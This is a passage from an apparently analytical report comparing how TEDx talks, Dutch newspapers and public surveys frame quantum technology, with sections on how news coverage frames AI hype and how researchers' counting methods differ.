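| Share of speakers who... | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| called quantum physics spooky, weird or similar | 30% | 16% |
| explained a quantum concept, among those who mentioned quantum 2.0 technology | 70% | 28% |
| mentioned a benefit* | 46% | 22% |
| mentioned a risk* | 6% | 4% |
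| mentioned social progress* | 12% | 4% |
| mentioned economic growth or competition* | 10% | 1% |
| mentioned quantum computers or simulators | 37% | 18% |
| expressed a mystical viewpoint | 2% | 24% |

*Leaving out speakers with a mystical viewpoint.

The gap between experts and non-experts remains, at about 24% against 14%, even without the talks that used Einstein's phrase "spooky action at a distance". Meinsma and colleagues had wondered whether experts were just more familiar with the phrase, but only 18 of the 115 talks used it, 11 of them by experts and 5 by non-experts.

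A simpler explanation is that experts say more about quantum physics. A physicist who talks about it for a quarter of an hour has many more chances to call it weird than a manager who mentions it once in a talk on leadership. That would also explain why experts mention more benefits, risks and devices. The researchers could test this by comparing experts with other speakers in only the 236 talks that were mainly about quantum physics. They warn that their significance tests are exploratory, partly because some speakers gave more than one talk.

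### Explanations, benefits and devices

Quantum 2.0 technology came up in 127 talks, and in 69 of them (54%) the speaker explained superposition, entanglement or contextuality. Speakers explained superposition in 57 talks, entanglement in 32 and contextuality in 31. The researchers report that 52 of 72 experts explained at least one of these concepts, which would be 72%, but their percentage and significance test both fit 52 of 74. They conclude that Grinbaum's complaint about accounts that skip the physics holds for non-experts but not for experts.

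The coders set a low bar for an explanation, though. They counted superposition as explained if a speaker used the misleading phrase that something is 0 and 1 at the same time. For entanglement, a speaker only had to say that two particles affect each other over a great distance, which many physicists would dispute. The coders used "contextuality" for the simpler idea that measuring a quantum system changes its state. So the 70% shows that most experts tried to explain something, but not how many listeners came away with a correct idea.

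A speaker can also explain a concept and call it weird. Allison MacDonald, who spoke at TEDxLangaraCollege in 2019, described a quantum ball that can be red and blue at the same time until someone looks at it. Meinsma and colleagues use her talk to illustrate all three kinds of explanation. MacDonald also said that superposition "is a little weird", which is enough under their rules for the talk to count as using the spooky frame. Vermaas would presumably object to the remark, but she made it while giving the kind of explanation he wants.

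The counts of benefits and risks exclude the 73 talks with a mystical viewpoint. Of the other 428, 146 (34%) mentioned a benefit, most often in health or energy, and 22 (5%) mentioned a risk, usually to security or privacy. Only 15 talks mentioned both. The small number that mentioned risks supports Roberson's worry that speakers neglect possible harms, but 275 talks, almost two thirds, mentioned neither benefits nor risks. Benefits from lasers, solar cells and other older products counted too. The economic frame does not always involve a race. In 2009, for example, one speaker said that products based on quantum mechanics make up over a fifth of gross national product.

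Computers and simulators were the quantum devices mentioned most often, in 120 talks (24%). Quantum networks and cryptography came up in 30 (6%), and sensors in only 2%, according to Meinsma.

### Telepathy and interconnectedness

In 73 talks (15%), the speaker expressed a mystical viewpoint, usually that quantum physics shows everything to be interconnected. Non-experts gave 56 of these talks and experts gave only 4. At a 2016 event in Springfield, one speaker linked quantum physics to "a kind of mental telepathy" and suggested that if just one more person took up a peaceful practice, peace might pass directly from mind to mind across the planet.

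TEDx rules on scientific evidence discourage such claims. In December 2012 TED also wrote to organisers about bad science and advised special care with speakers who try to fuse science and spirituality. The coders noted whether TED had marked a talk as falling outside its guidelines, but the published results do not show how many of the 73 were marked.

Spooky language and mysticism look quite separate in these talks, since experts use more spooky language but almost no mysticism. Critics sometimes treat spooky language as a step towards mysticism. Vermaas worries that enigmatic talk will make listeners feel unable to follow, whereas mystical speakers give them a false sense that they understand. That false sense may be worse for public debate, because people then argue from wrong ideas.

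### Krister Shalm's dancers

One of the article's own examples, the line about "spooky action at a distance" from Krister Shalm's 2012 talk, shows how crude the measure is. Under the coding rules, Einstein's phrase is enough to count the talk, and the coders recorded only the first sentence that fitted. The data don't record that Shalm mentioned the spooky name in order to replace it with "partner dancing".

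The rest of the talk is harder to classify. It featured dancers, a magician and a live jazz band, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watch IQC's dancing quantum physicist at TEDxWaterloo* (2012). In *The Physics*, Shalm explains that he and nine other dancers put together a routine about quantum computing, and that he needed a large crowd of dancers to convey a quantum computer's exponential speed-up. He and the magician, Dan Trommater, also developed a card trick to illustrate the surprising correlations between entangled particles. In a later essay for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Shalm compares quantum mechanics to a poem written in mathematics. He thinks that, like any poem, it can't be fully translated, which is why many quantum phenomena appear strange in everyday terms.

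For Shalm, the strangeness comes largely from the translation, which is close to what Vermaas would like physicists to tell people. But Shalm also put a magician on stage, and has given another talk with Trommater on the similarities between quantum physics and the world of Harry Potter. The coders counted a phrase that Shalm was setting aside, but no code covers the use of magic, which someone who dislikes mystification might mind more than the word "spooky".

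The study's title raises a similar doubt. It comes from a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, "Everything 'quantum' is spooky and weird", in a 2017 talk called *What Quantum Computing Isn't*. Aaronson is well known for correcting exaggerations about quantum computers, so he may have been describing a popular image rather than endorsing it, and a yes-or-no code doesn't distinguish between the two.

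Counting talks is a good way to test claims about how widespread a feature is. This count shows that spooky words are neither universal nor rare, and that few of the talks discuss risks. But it treats a talk that says "weird" once the same as one with fifteen minutes of ghostly metaphors. It also has no category for talks that present quantum physics as ordinary and comprehensible. Meinsma and colleagues suggest adding one, since a talk with no spooky words might fit it or might barely touch on the subject. They also stress that a count can't show why speakers chose their words or how audiences interpreted them.

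### Interviews with people outside physics

Meinsma and colleagues found that the non-experts needed a closer look. A Leiden group that includes Julia Cramer, who co-wrote the TEDx study, published a follow-up in August 2026. For *Making Sense of Quantum Technology*, Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve people whose work touches on quantum technology but who have no master's degree in the subject: three in policy, three in funding, two at quantum companies, two ethicists and two journalists. The researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts, and all but one worked for Dutch organisations. The interviews lasted 55 minutes on average, and the interviewers asked people to explain things as they would to a colleague.

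Löffler and colleagues found little spooky language. They marked it 12 times across four interviews, and marked mystical ideas in only one interview. They marked the idea that the subject is complex or too difficult 20 times. One person in funding expected knowledge of quantum technology to stay among its developers because it was too specialised for the public. Vermaas wants to prevent this sort of belief, but people evidently hold it even without spooky language.

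The comparison with TEDx depends on how one counts. The frame appeared in four of the twelve interviews, or a third, so if the researchers had counted presence, as the TEDx study did, it would look more common among these non-experts than among the non-expert TEDx speakers. But an interview is much longer than a talk, and the interviewers asked people to explain entanglement, which invites a remark about how odd it is. Twelve people are also too few to conclude much about non-experts in general, whichever way one counts.

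One of the journalists described a long argument with an editor who thought a Delft experiment on entanglement could not be right. To the journalist, the story was newsworthy because someone had measured a result that defied logic.

The people interviewed were also cautious about the future. The researchers marked hype 12 times, alarmism 8 times and a balanced view 87 times, whereas only 4% of the TEDx talks mentioned both benefits and risks. The researchers think the setting explains much of this difference, since someone talking privately for an hour does not need to win over a crowd and may want to seem sensible to the interviewer. The two lead researchers divided up the interviews, with only one coded by both, and settled their differences by discussion, so the boundary between hype and balance is less certain than it looks from these counts.

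Cautious interviewees could still be wrong. One employee of a quantum company expected the quantum internet to make information travel so fast that nobody would have to wait for it, but the main purpose of such a network is security. Löffler and colleagues believe their interviews support de Jong, because people discussed social questions sensibly without detailed technical knowledge. But this employee was wrong about what the network is for, which is the one thing de Jong thinks people do need to know.

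### Speakers and audiences at TED

Meinsma and colleagues gave every talk the same weight, however many people saw it, but online audiences vary widely in size. Segal, Lary and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks*, studied 1,239 talks from the main TED conferences and channel, published between 2006 and 2013. The least popular had about 13,000 views on YouTube and the most popular about 36 million. If TEDx talks on quantum physics are similar, a few of them will have shaped the public's impression far more than the rest, and nobody has checked whether those few describe quantum physics as spooky.

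Segal and colleagues tested whether clearer talks get more likes and views. They had a language model, GPT-4o, score each transcript 50 times for clarity of explanation, from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores. Talk length and public interest in TED at the time explained 11% of the variation in likes (on a logarithmic scale). Adding the topic, and whether the talk was scientific, raised this to 19.5%, and adding clarity raised it to 29%. A talk that scored 0.6 points higher for clarity had roughly 70% more likes, other things being equal. The result for views was similar. Scientific talks did no worse than others.

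The correlation between clarity and likes fell from 0.37 to 0.14 in a later sample of 481 talks from 2017 and 2019. Segal and colleagues attribute this to TED's growing professionalism. TED coaches its speakers heavily, and by 2019 nearly all talks scored high on clarity, so viewers had little difference to respond to. Clarity may matter more in TEDx talks, whose speakers are more varied, but this study did not include them.

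GPT-4o's scores may reflect more than the quality of the transcripts. Famous TED talks are all over the internet, and a model trained on that text may have learned which ones people admire. When the prompt described the model as an expert on university teaching, its clarity scores for the 2010 talks correlated with likes at 0.22. When the prompt mentioned TED, the correlation was 0.39. Segal and colleagues conclude that clarity means different things in a lecture and a TED talk. That is plausible, but the word "TED" might also have led the model to draw on what it had learned about successful TED talks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash also gave higher scores to the more popular talks, but the correlations were weaker, at about 0.25 and 0.27.

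None of this shows whether spooky words help or hurt. A speaker can be clear and still call superposition weird, as MacDonald did, and a viewer can like a talk without understanding it or wanting a say in the technology. Researchers could combine the TEDx codes with view counts to see whether spooky talks attract larger audiences, but only an experiment can properly separate the effect of the words from that of everything else about the speaker.

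### Nobody seems to have counted AI talks

No comparable count of AI talks at TED or TEDx seems to exist. The claim that speakers present AI as magical therefore rests on impressions and selected examples, and it could overstate or understate how often they do so. Even Meinsma and Cramer, who know the field well, expected more spooky language in the quantum talks than they found. The TED study cannot provide the missing count because its technology category (199 of the early talks) does not separate AI from other inventions, and its latest talks date from 2019.

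A study of AI talks would need to adapt the TEDx method. A search for "quantum" finds most talks on quantum physics, but speakers on AI may say "algorithm", "machine learning", "robot" or the name of a product. Coders would have to distinguish "it works like magic", which may only mean that something is convenient, from the suggestion that nobody can understand how it works. Speakers also say so often that a system "learns", "knows" or "decides" that nearly every talk would contain anthropomorphic language, and a yes-or-no code would show little difference between them. Researchers would do better to count such verbs per thousand words, and to compare talks from before and after November 2022, when many listeners first used a chatbot.

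The Dutch interviewees brought up AI unprompted, comparing it with quantum technology 34 times, mostly to judge how much quantum technology might change society. An ethicist called AI a general-purpose technology that would change private and working life, and did not expect the same of quantum technology. A policy official said nobody had foreseen people using AI as a therapist or best friend. Both used AI as a familiar example to help them think about quantum technology.

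## How newspapers describe quantum technology and AI

Newspaper stories, unlike TEDx talks, have to get past an editor, and most people are more likely to meet new science in the news than in a recorded talk. Meinsma and four co-authors therefore repeated the TEDx count on Dutch newspapers, with nearly the same coding rules. Studies of AI news use different coding rules from these and from one another, and their results conflict.

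### Six Dutch newspapers, 2009 to 2021

Meinsma and her co-authors searched six national papers (NRC, de Volkskrant, Trouw, Het Parool, De Telegraaf and Algemeen Dagblad) for "quantum" and its Dutch spelling "kwantum". They found 2,240 different articles from 2009 to 2021, but most had little or nothing to do with physics. In 599 of them, the word was only part of a name, such as the Dutch company Kwantum or the James Bond film *Quantum of Solace*. The 698 relevant articles average about nine per paper per year.

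The researchers coded a random sample of 385 articles. NRC and de Volkskrant published 72% of them, while the two mass-market papers, De Telegraaf and Algemeen Dagblad, published only 10%. More than half of the articles appeared on a Saturday, and 46% appeared in a science section. The results therefore mainly describe weekend and science coverage in NRC and de Volkskrant.

In 93 articles (24.2%), the writer or someone quoted called quantum physics weird, bizarre, spooky or something similar. Benefits came up in 128 articles (33.2%) and risks in 21 (5.5%). Ten articles expressed a mystical viewpoint. Of the 178 articles that referred to quantum technology, 90 explained superposition, entanglement or contextuality.

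In October 2019, Google announced that its quantum computer had taken 200 seconds to finish a task that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. Het Parool reported Google's view that the long-term possibilities were endless, and gave faster weather forecasts as an example. De Telegraaf ended its story by warning that a quantum computer could crack the encryption of e-mail "in the blink of an eye". Under these codes, the passage in Het Parool would count as a benefit and the one in De Telegraaf as a risk.

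The researchers estimate the share of spooky articles at between 19.9% and 28.4%, with 95% confidence. This interval assumes they sampled from an unlimited supply of articles, but they coded more than half of the 698, so the interval for what these six newspapers printed is narrower, at about 21% to 27%.

The coding was also more reliable than in the TEDx study. Two people independently coded 78 articles, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for the spooky frame, 0.89 for benefits and 0.84 for risks. The TEDx coders agreed poorly on benefits, so the newspaper figure for benefits is much more reliable.

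The count leaves out 33 articles that matter to Vermaas's argument. The researchers discarded them before coding because the writers used quantum physics only as a byword for something difficult, or admitted that they did not understand it. One writer conveyed somebody's ignorance of the Bible by comparing it to their knowledge of quantum mechanics. A joke like that presents quantum physics as impossible for ordinary people to understand more directly than the word "weird" does, and it can reach readers who never open the science pages.

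### Headlines and opening paragraphs

Many readers read only the top of an article, and journalists usually put the most important information there. Meinsma and her co-authors therefore checked which frames appeared in the headline, subheading or opening paragraph of the 234 news reports and features in the sample. They found at least one frame there in 49 articles. Benefits appeared 25 times, spooky language 15, explanations of quantum phenomena 11, the economy or competition 6, risks 3, mystical ideas 2 and social progress 1.

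About one report in nine opened with a benefit, one in sixteen opened with something spooky, and roughly four in five opened with none of these frames. The figure for spooky openings is less certain than the others because the coders agreed only moderately on which openings counted as spooky (alpha 0.54).

Benefits and spooky wording often appear at the top of reports, and the researchers warn that this may make them especially influential. But journalists don't seem to favor them for that position, and they appear there often mainly because they are common overall. Most frames appeared at the top in 20% to 30% of the reports that contained them, and risks did so slightly more often than the rest. Explanations were an exception at only 15.5%, so a reader who stops after the first paragraph is more likely to miss the explanation than the spooky wording.

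### Newspapers and TEDx talks side by side

| | TEDx talks (501) | Dutch articles (385) |
|---|---|---|
| Spooky or enigmatic | 23% | 24% |
| Mystical viewpoint | 15% | 3% |
| Benefit | 34%* | 33% |
| Risk | 5%* | 5% |
| Economic growth or competition | 5%* | 9% |
| Social progress | 7%* | 3% |
| Explanation, where quantum technology came up | 54% | 51% |
| Quantum computers or simulators | 24% | 40% |
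| Quantum sensors | 2% | 0.5% |

*Leaving out talks with a mystical viewpoint.

Newspaper articles and TEDx talks are almost equally likely to use spooky words, and the shares that mention benefits, mention risks or give explanations are also similar. That is surprising, because the texts differ in language, country and kind of author. The match may be a little misleading, because a 15-minute talk contains more words than most news articles, so newspapers probably use spooky words more densely.

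Talks and newspaper articles differ most in the share that are mystical, with 73 talks and 10 articles. Editing is an obvious explanation. Most of the mystical speakers were non-experts invited by local volunteers. Healers and motivational speakers get far fewer chances to explain quantum physics in newspapers, because science journalists write many of the articles and can ask physicists to check them. Mystical ideas may still get into a newspaper through someone interviewed about another subject. In 2017, for example, a theologian told an interviewer that it was comforting to find quantum physics showing that everything is connected.

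If this is right, editors filter out people and claims, but not words like "bizarre". An editor who asked a physicist whether entanglement is bizarre might well hear that it is, since experts used such words more than other TEDx speakers did. Strangeness can also make a story newsworthy, as it did for the journalist who argued with an editor over the Delft experiment.

Part of the gap comes from the coding rules, though. Meinsma and her co-authors discarded another 33 articles that briefly linked quantum physics to consciousness, the paranormal or the nature of reality without explaining any physics. If the sample is typical, about 18 of the 698 relevant articles (3%) have a mystical viewpoint. Adding the 33 would give 51 out of 731, or 7%, which is still half the TEDx share. The fair figure is probably between 3% and 7%, because the researchers also removed passing mentions from the TEDx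 set.

Nationality could explain some of the remaining difference between the talks and the newspapers. Only 18 of the 501 talks took place in the Netherlands, too few to show whether Dutch speakers are less mystical than others. Counting American newspapers by the same rules would help separate the effect of editing from the effect of country.

### AI in three American newspapers before ChatGPT

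Studies of AI news mostly measure whether the tone is favourable and seldom whether writers call the technology magical, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the quantum ones. Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. ChatGPT came out five months after that period ended.

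Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. In the remaining 17% neither dominated. The overall lead for benefits owes a lot to The Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles and was the most favourable of the three:

| | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal (100) | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times (60) | 38% | 43% |
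| The Washington Post (48) | 29% | 50% |

If each paper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%.

The most commonly mentioned benefit was that AI worked well, in 57% of the articles, and the most common drawback was that it didn't, in 53%. A few articles made both points about different products or tasks. Only five articles mentioned fear of mass job losses, which had been prominent in the debate of the 2010s.

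Most articles contained neither hype rhetoric nor disappointment rhetoric. Hype rhetoric was usually confined to a sentence or two, which Vicsek and colleagues linked to people in the industry. Disappointment rhetoric was more common and sometimes shaped a whole article, including its headline. The Wall Street Journal had a favourable tone but used no more hype rhetoric than the other two newspapers, and it ran pieces with titles such as "Why Artificial Intelligence Isn't Intelligent".

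The number of articles about AI in these newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023. The period studied had less coverage than 2019 but more than the early 2010s, so whether attention was rising depends on the starting point. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a hype phase, mainly because the coverage lacked grand language.

### Whom the articles quote

Vicsek and colleagues also noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted as having a stake both company staff and university researchers who described their own systems.

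| People quoted | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake (52 articles) | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others (115) | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or nobody at all (41) | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story can determine both whom the reporter quotes and how positive the article sounds, so favourable articles that quote companies are not enough to show that the companies influenced the coverage. A reporter who covers the launch of a voice assistant calls the company, and the news is that the product does something new. A reporter who investigates a biased hiring program looks for people it has harmed, and the company may refuse to comment. In both cases the tone would probably have been much the same whoever the reporter had quoted.

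A reporter may also plan a critical article first and then look for critics to quote. The last group includes articles that quote no one, and columnists often write because they have a complaint. The framing also varied by newspaper. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, costs dominated in 38% of those in The New York Times but only 7% of those in The Wall Street Journal. A close reading showed that when these articles were negative, the journalists had added their own criticism.

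Researchers could come closer to identifying the cause by comparing articles about the same product launch that quote an outside critic with articles that don't. Even then, reporters would have chosen whether to call a critic, so the articles might differ in other ways too.

A founder who gives a TEDx talk about a new AI product is much like the only person quoted in a newspaper article, except that no journalist can add a critical paragraph. If newspapers are any guide, such talks should be more favourable than AI news as a whole, but nobody has measured whether they are.

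Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* takes a harsher view of the press, arguing that industry sources tend to lead the coverage. The American sample partly supports this view. Of its 208 articles, 155 quoted somebody from a company or business, while only eight quoted an activist. But more than half the articles pointed out technical shortcomings, so the claim that journalists are uncritical fits this sample less well.

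### Coverage after ChatGPT

Grand language about AI became common after ChatGPT's release, at least in Britain. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) examines 240 British articles from March to December 2023 that mentioned generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in the headline or opening. Graves-Sandriman used software to search for words typical of each theme, then checked the results by hand and dropped any word that the writer had negated or questioned. Words such as "revolution", "transform" and "breakthrough" appeared in 63.8% of the articles, compared with 32.1% of articles about big data (the analysis of very large data sets) in the same search.

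The British articles contained more positive words than negative ones, but they mentioned concerns more than benefits. Calling a technology revolutionary can express fear as well as enthusiasm. Journalists tended to describe benefits in general terms, such as "opportunities", but to name specific dangers, especially misinformation and a threat to human existence.

Words that made AI sound human appeared in 14.6% of the British articles. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports a roughly similar pattern in 18,032 English-language articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Journalists sometimes described language models as if they had minds, but this was not the dominant style, and it varied more between outlets than between regions of the world. Critics of this style therefore need to look at particular newsrooms as well as at the press in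 general.

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) tested the complaint that newspapers illustrate AI with humanoid robots. In 818 images from six German print media, published in 2019 and in 2022/23, people were the main subject more often than robots were.

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compared 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language newspaper articles, the latest from July 2024. They used software to find recurring topics, then read typical examples closely. Comparisons between AI and human beings were about equally common in both languages. The English-language articles covered corporate investment and the rivalry between the United States and China, which the Spanish-language ones hardly mentioned. Spanish-language writers paid more attention to jobs, education and European regulation. Paganoni and Becerra capped the number of articles from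 each paper and found the Spanish-language ones through the papers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories. Their collection is therefore better for comparing languages than for measuring change over time.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of The New York Times, the Dutch de Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found fascination with ChatGPT, but also more tension and doubt than the researchers think people assume. The coverage repeatedly suggests that AI is certain to advance but that nobody knows where it will lead, a pattern the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability". For anyone who thinks citizens have a right to shape a technology, this is a problem even when the articles are critical, because readers have little reason to debate something that seems certain to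 happen anyway.

For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 Danish articles about companies' use of AI and judged 47% of them positive and 32% neutral. They recommended that journalists write more about barriers, limitations and companies that do not use AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), by contrast, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news stories compared with those elsewhere. If that is right, the American newspapers that researchers often study are a poor guide to what readers in other countries see.

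### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the coverage itself, since a business story in Denmark and an opinion piece in Washington describe AI differently. But much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 125,567 articles from American news sources that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020 for four dramatic frames, which were an international or commercial race, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 2.6% of the articles matched any of them. For the race, an article counted only if a term such as "arms race" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Graves-Sandriman counted an article if it contained a single word from a long list, and got 63.8%. Neither figure measures the share of hyped articles, because Imbrie and colleagues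 would miss a hyped article that used other phrases, and Graves-Sandriman would count a sober one that contained the word "transform". Imbrie and colleagues also searched press releases, and found more of the four frames on PR Newswire, which distributes company announcements, than in any newspaper.

People and software can also disagree about the same text. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,588 articles published in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and mid-November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Eleven trained coders read the articles, and a computer program sorted them by topic and by the emotional tone of the words. Both methods found that progress was the most common frame and ethics the least common. But the coders found mostly favourable positions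 on progress and the economy, and the program found mostly unfavourable ones.

Zai and colleagues attribute this to the program's poor handling of context. An article about software that spots tumours early is full of grim words even though the news is good. The two methods also differed in whom they counted as actors. Politicians made up 33% of the actors the program found but only 3% of those the coders found, because the program counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, while the coders counted only people who offered an interpretation of AI. Many recent studies of AI news rely on automated tone scores, so human readers need to check their findings on whether coverage is negative or positive.

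Another reason is that "AI" means different things in different studies. *AI in the German Media*, a study of four years of newspaper coverage, distinguishes between particular AI systems and AI in general, and criticizes hype researchers for taking the term for granted. A journalist can be sober about a particular translation program and still expect AI in general to change everything, and a single tone score for the article would mix the two attitudes. The balance between coverage of particular systems and of AI in general probably also changed after ChatGPT, when many writers began to use "AI" mainly for chatbots.

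Researchers who look for hype in texts about an exciting event are likely to find it. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) is a close reading of how established news sources covered ChatGPT's arrival. It finds "significant hype" and attributes hasty adoption in colleges to it. This method can show how hype works but doesn't measure how common it is.

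### Judging hype by what happened later

All these studies classify wording, but they don't test whether it gave readers a good idea of what was coming. Researchers can now check this for the articles from 2021 and 2022.

Vicsek and colleagues quote two newspaper statements as examples of disappointment with AI. On 16 July 2021 The New York Times looked back at IBM's AI system Watson and concluded that "the grand visions of the past are gone". On 29 June 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to researchers, it was "now time to reset expectations" for AI. The article also warned that businesses were exaggerating what the technology could do and that this misled policymakers.

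Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025.

The sentence about Watson is still true if it concerns only Watson, since IBM's plans for that system did fail. But the article also presented Watson as an example of hubris around AI generally, and a reader who took it as a sign that AI was stalling would have been wrong. Likewise, the Wall Street Journal may well have been right that companies were exaggerating what their products could do in June 2022, but readers who lowered their expectations for the future that summer were less prepared for what followed than readers who ignored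 the advice.

The excited language of the same month has aged better. Six days before the advice to reset expectations, The Wall Street Journal printed the statement that "we are unquestionably living in the golden era of AI" in an article about Amazon's work on making its assistant Alexa imitate the voices of real people, including the dead. Vicsek and colleagues treat the statement as hype rhetoric regardless of what happened afterwards, because their definition concerns only the wording. But people who complain about hype usually mean that a claim is exaggerated, and in that sense it is now hard to call this statement hype.

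This does not make the speaker a good forecaster. "Golden era" specifies no ability or date, so almost any progress would fit it. A company can also make a claim that turns out to be true without good evidence for it. And a mathematics score doesn't show whether AI has improved people's lives, which was also among the claims in some of the grander statements. The test supports the narrower point that cautious wording can mislead readers as much as excited wording.

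Nine in ten of the American articles concentrated on the present. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that describing AI's current faults without discussing its future may lead readers to assume that little will change. A cautious article can have this effect even when every sentence in it is true. This is framing in Entman's sense, because the effect comes from what the writer selects. Articles that did compare the present with the future mostly expected AI to improve.

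Writers can choose their words carefully, and reject "magical", while still expecting fast progress in AI. On 17 June 2022 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote in The Washington Post about claims that a Google chatbot was sentient. They urged journalists to hold power to account and not to fall for "seemingly magical AI systems". That advice still holds, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show that a chatbot has feelings or that its makers deserve less scrutiny. But Gebru and Mitchell also told engineers to stop claiming that they were building "über-intelligence", and readers could easily take this to mean that very capable systems were not on the way.

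In the Dutch stories about Google's quantum computer, Het Parool's example of faster weather forecasts was doubtful from the start. Meinsma cites an expert who called the idea "really far-fetched". De Telegraaf warned that encryption would fall "in the blink of an eye", but seven years later nobody has built a quantum computer that can do this. De Telegraaf also suggested that a secret service should start looking for an alternative to its codes, which was sensible advice given de Wolf's point about stored messages.

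## What surveys show about public views, and who finds AI magical

Researchers need surveys to learn what people believe, because counts of talks and articles show only what speakers and journalists present to them. For both quantum technology and AI, the survey answers differ from what experts expected.

### Nobody in the British workshops said "spooky"

In 2017 EPSRC, the British council that funds engineering and physical science, commissioned a public dialogue on quantum technology. According to *Quantum Technologies Public Dialogue Report* (Busby, Digby and Fu, 2018), 40 academics, company representatives and policy makers first predicted what the public would think. Some suspected that people would find the subject "spooky" or "weird", and that this might keep them from engaging with it. Vermaas made a similar argument that year. Then, between September and November, 77 people in Oxford,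 Glasgow, Birmingham and York each attended two full-day workshops, and none of them called quantum physics spooky or weird.

According to Busby and colleagues, the participants did not know enough about the subject to have reached that conclusion. Most knew the word "quantum", but they connected it with advanced science, space, the film *Quantum of Solace*, or kitchen appliances and cleaning products with the word in their brand names. The responses closest to the spooky frame came from Oxford, where more participants followed science or had relatives who worked in it. Some people there associated quantum physics with something counterintuitive or "a disruption of the natural order". Seeing quantum physics as strange was therefore associated with knowing more about it, presumably because people who follow popular science hear it described that way.

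The sample was only 77 people. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, the result would only make it unlikely that more than about 4% of the public would volunteer such a word.

Part of Vermaas's argument still fits these participants. They generally arrived believing that quantum technology was complicated and a matter for experts, though they had come to this belief without the spooky frame. "It's for clever people only," one person in Glasgow said. Those with fewer qualifications and less interest in science tended to be anxious about discussing it at all.

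The belief weakened when participants heard about uses that mattered to them, such as medical scanners and bank security. By the end of the first day they were asking who controls the funding, who profits, and what happens if someone builds a code-breaking computer before quantum encryption is ready. They also tended to see the technologies as improvements on existing ones, though the experts had expected them to see a revolution. Participants had assumed that academics routinely consider the social effects of their work, and when they learned this was not standard practice, they wanted an oversight body with members from outside the field.

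The physics helped less. In Birmingham, half the participants rated their interest in science at five or lower out of ten. Between workshops, the Birmingham group visited a laboratory, where the speakers' terms confused some of them and nobody could show them a gravity sensor at work. They came back less enthusiastic than the others, but their enthusiasm recovered after more discussion of applications. This supports de Jong's view that people can debate a technology once they know what it does. However, the experts had advised the organisers to concentrate on applications because the theory was too hard, so the workshops didn't test whether a good explanation of the physics would help. A body that funds quantum research also paid for the workshops, and researchers from the field sat in on the discussions, which may have encouraged positive views.

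### How many people have heard of quantum technology

Larger surveys give high or low figures for awareness depending on the question. *Public Dialogue on Quantum Computing* (Williams, Busby and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,013 people in Britain. It found that 92% had heard of quantum physics, including 52% who knew hardly anything about it. For quantum computers, 60% had heard of them and only 11% said they knew a fair amount or a lot. About 71% had not heard of quantum computers or knew hardly anything about them. This is close to Meinsma's finding, cited in The Quantum Insider's *How to Communicate About Quantum Technology*, that roughly two in three people have heard little or nothing about quantum technology.

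In April 2025 the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,037 adults in France and 2,056 in Germany, according to The Quantum Insider's *Europeans Back Quantum Tech to Tackle Big Challenges, New Survey Shows* (2025). Two accounts reported the results accurately but framed them differently. World Quantum Day's *New Survey Reveals Public Support for Quantum Science and Technology* (2025) stressed that 78% were aware of quantum technology and that 53% were excited about what it might do for healthcare. Digital Watch Observatory's *Europe struggles to explain quantum to its citizens* stressed that nearly half had heard the term but did not know what it meant.

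Digital Watch Observatory also wrote that only a third "truly understand" quantum technology. But YouGov recorded people's own reports of their understanding, and someone who mistakenly believes that a quantum computer tries every answer at once would probably say they understood it.

In a 2024 paper in the Journal of Physics Communications, van de Merbel, Peer and Willems reported on a survey that directly tested 145 Leiden residents' knowledge of quantum phenomena. According to Leiden University's *Do you know how quantum can change society?* (2024), a neighbourhood association distributed the survey in connection with an event in a relatively well-educated district. Participants saw pictures and internet memes about quantum phenomena and chose the matching description. For one meme, the right answer was that measuring a particle can change its behaviour, and a wrong answer was that thinking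 hard about small particles can give a different outcome. The researchers worked with experts to write wrong answers that were not so silly that they gave away the right one.

The residents saw quantum science as important and admirable, and most wanted to learn more, but they felt disconnected from developments in the field. CSIRO's *Exploring Public Dialogue on Quantum Technologies* reports a similar pattern in an Australian pilot dialogue, where participants came with a strong interest in science but limited familiarity with quantum technology. Critics of the spooky frame would predict this mix of admiration and distance, but people might also feel this way simply because the subject is remote from daily life. These surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

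### What students bring to class

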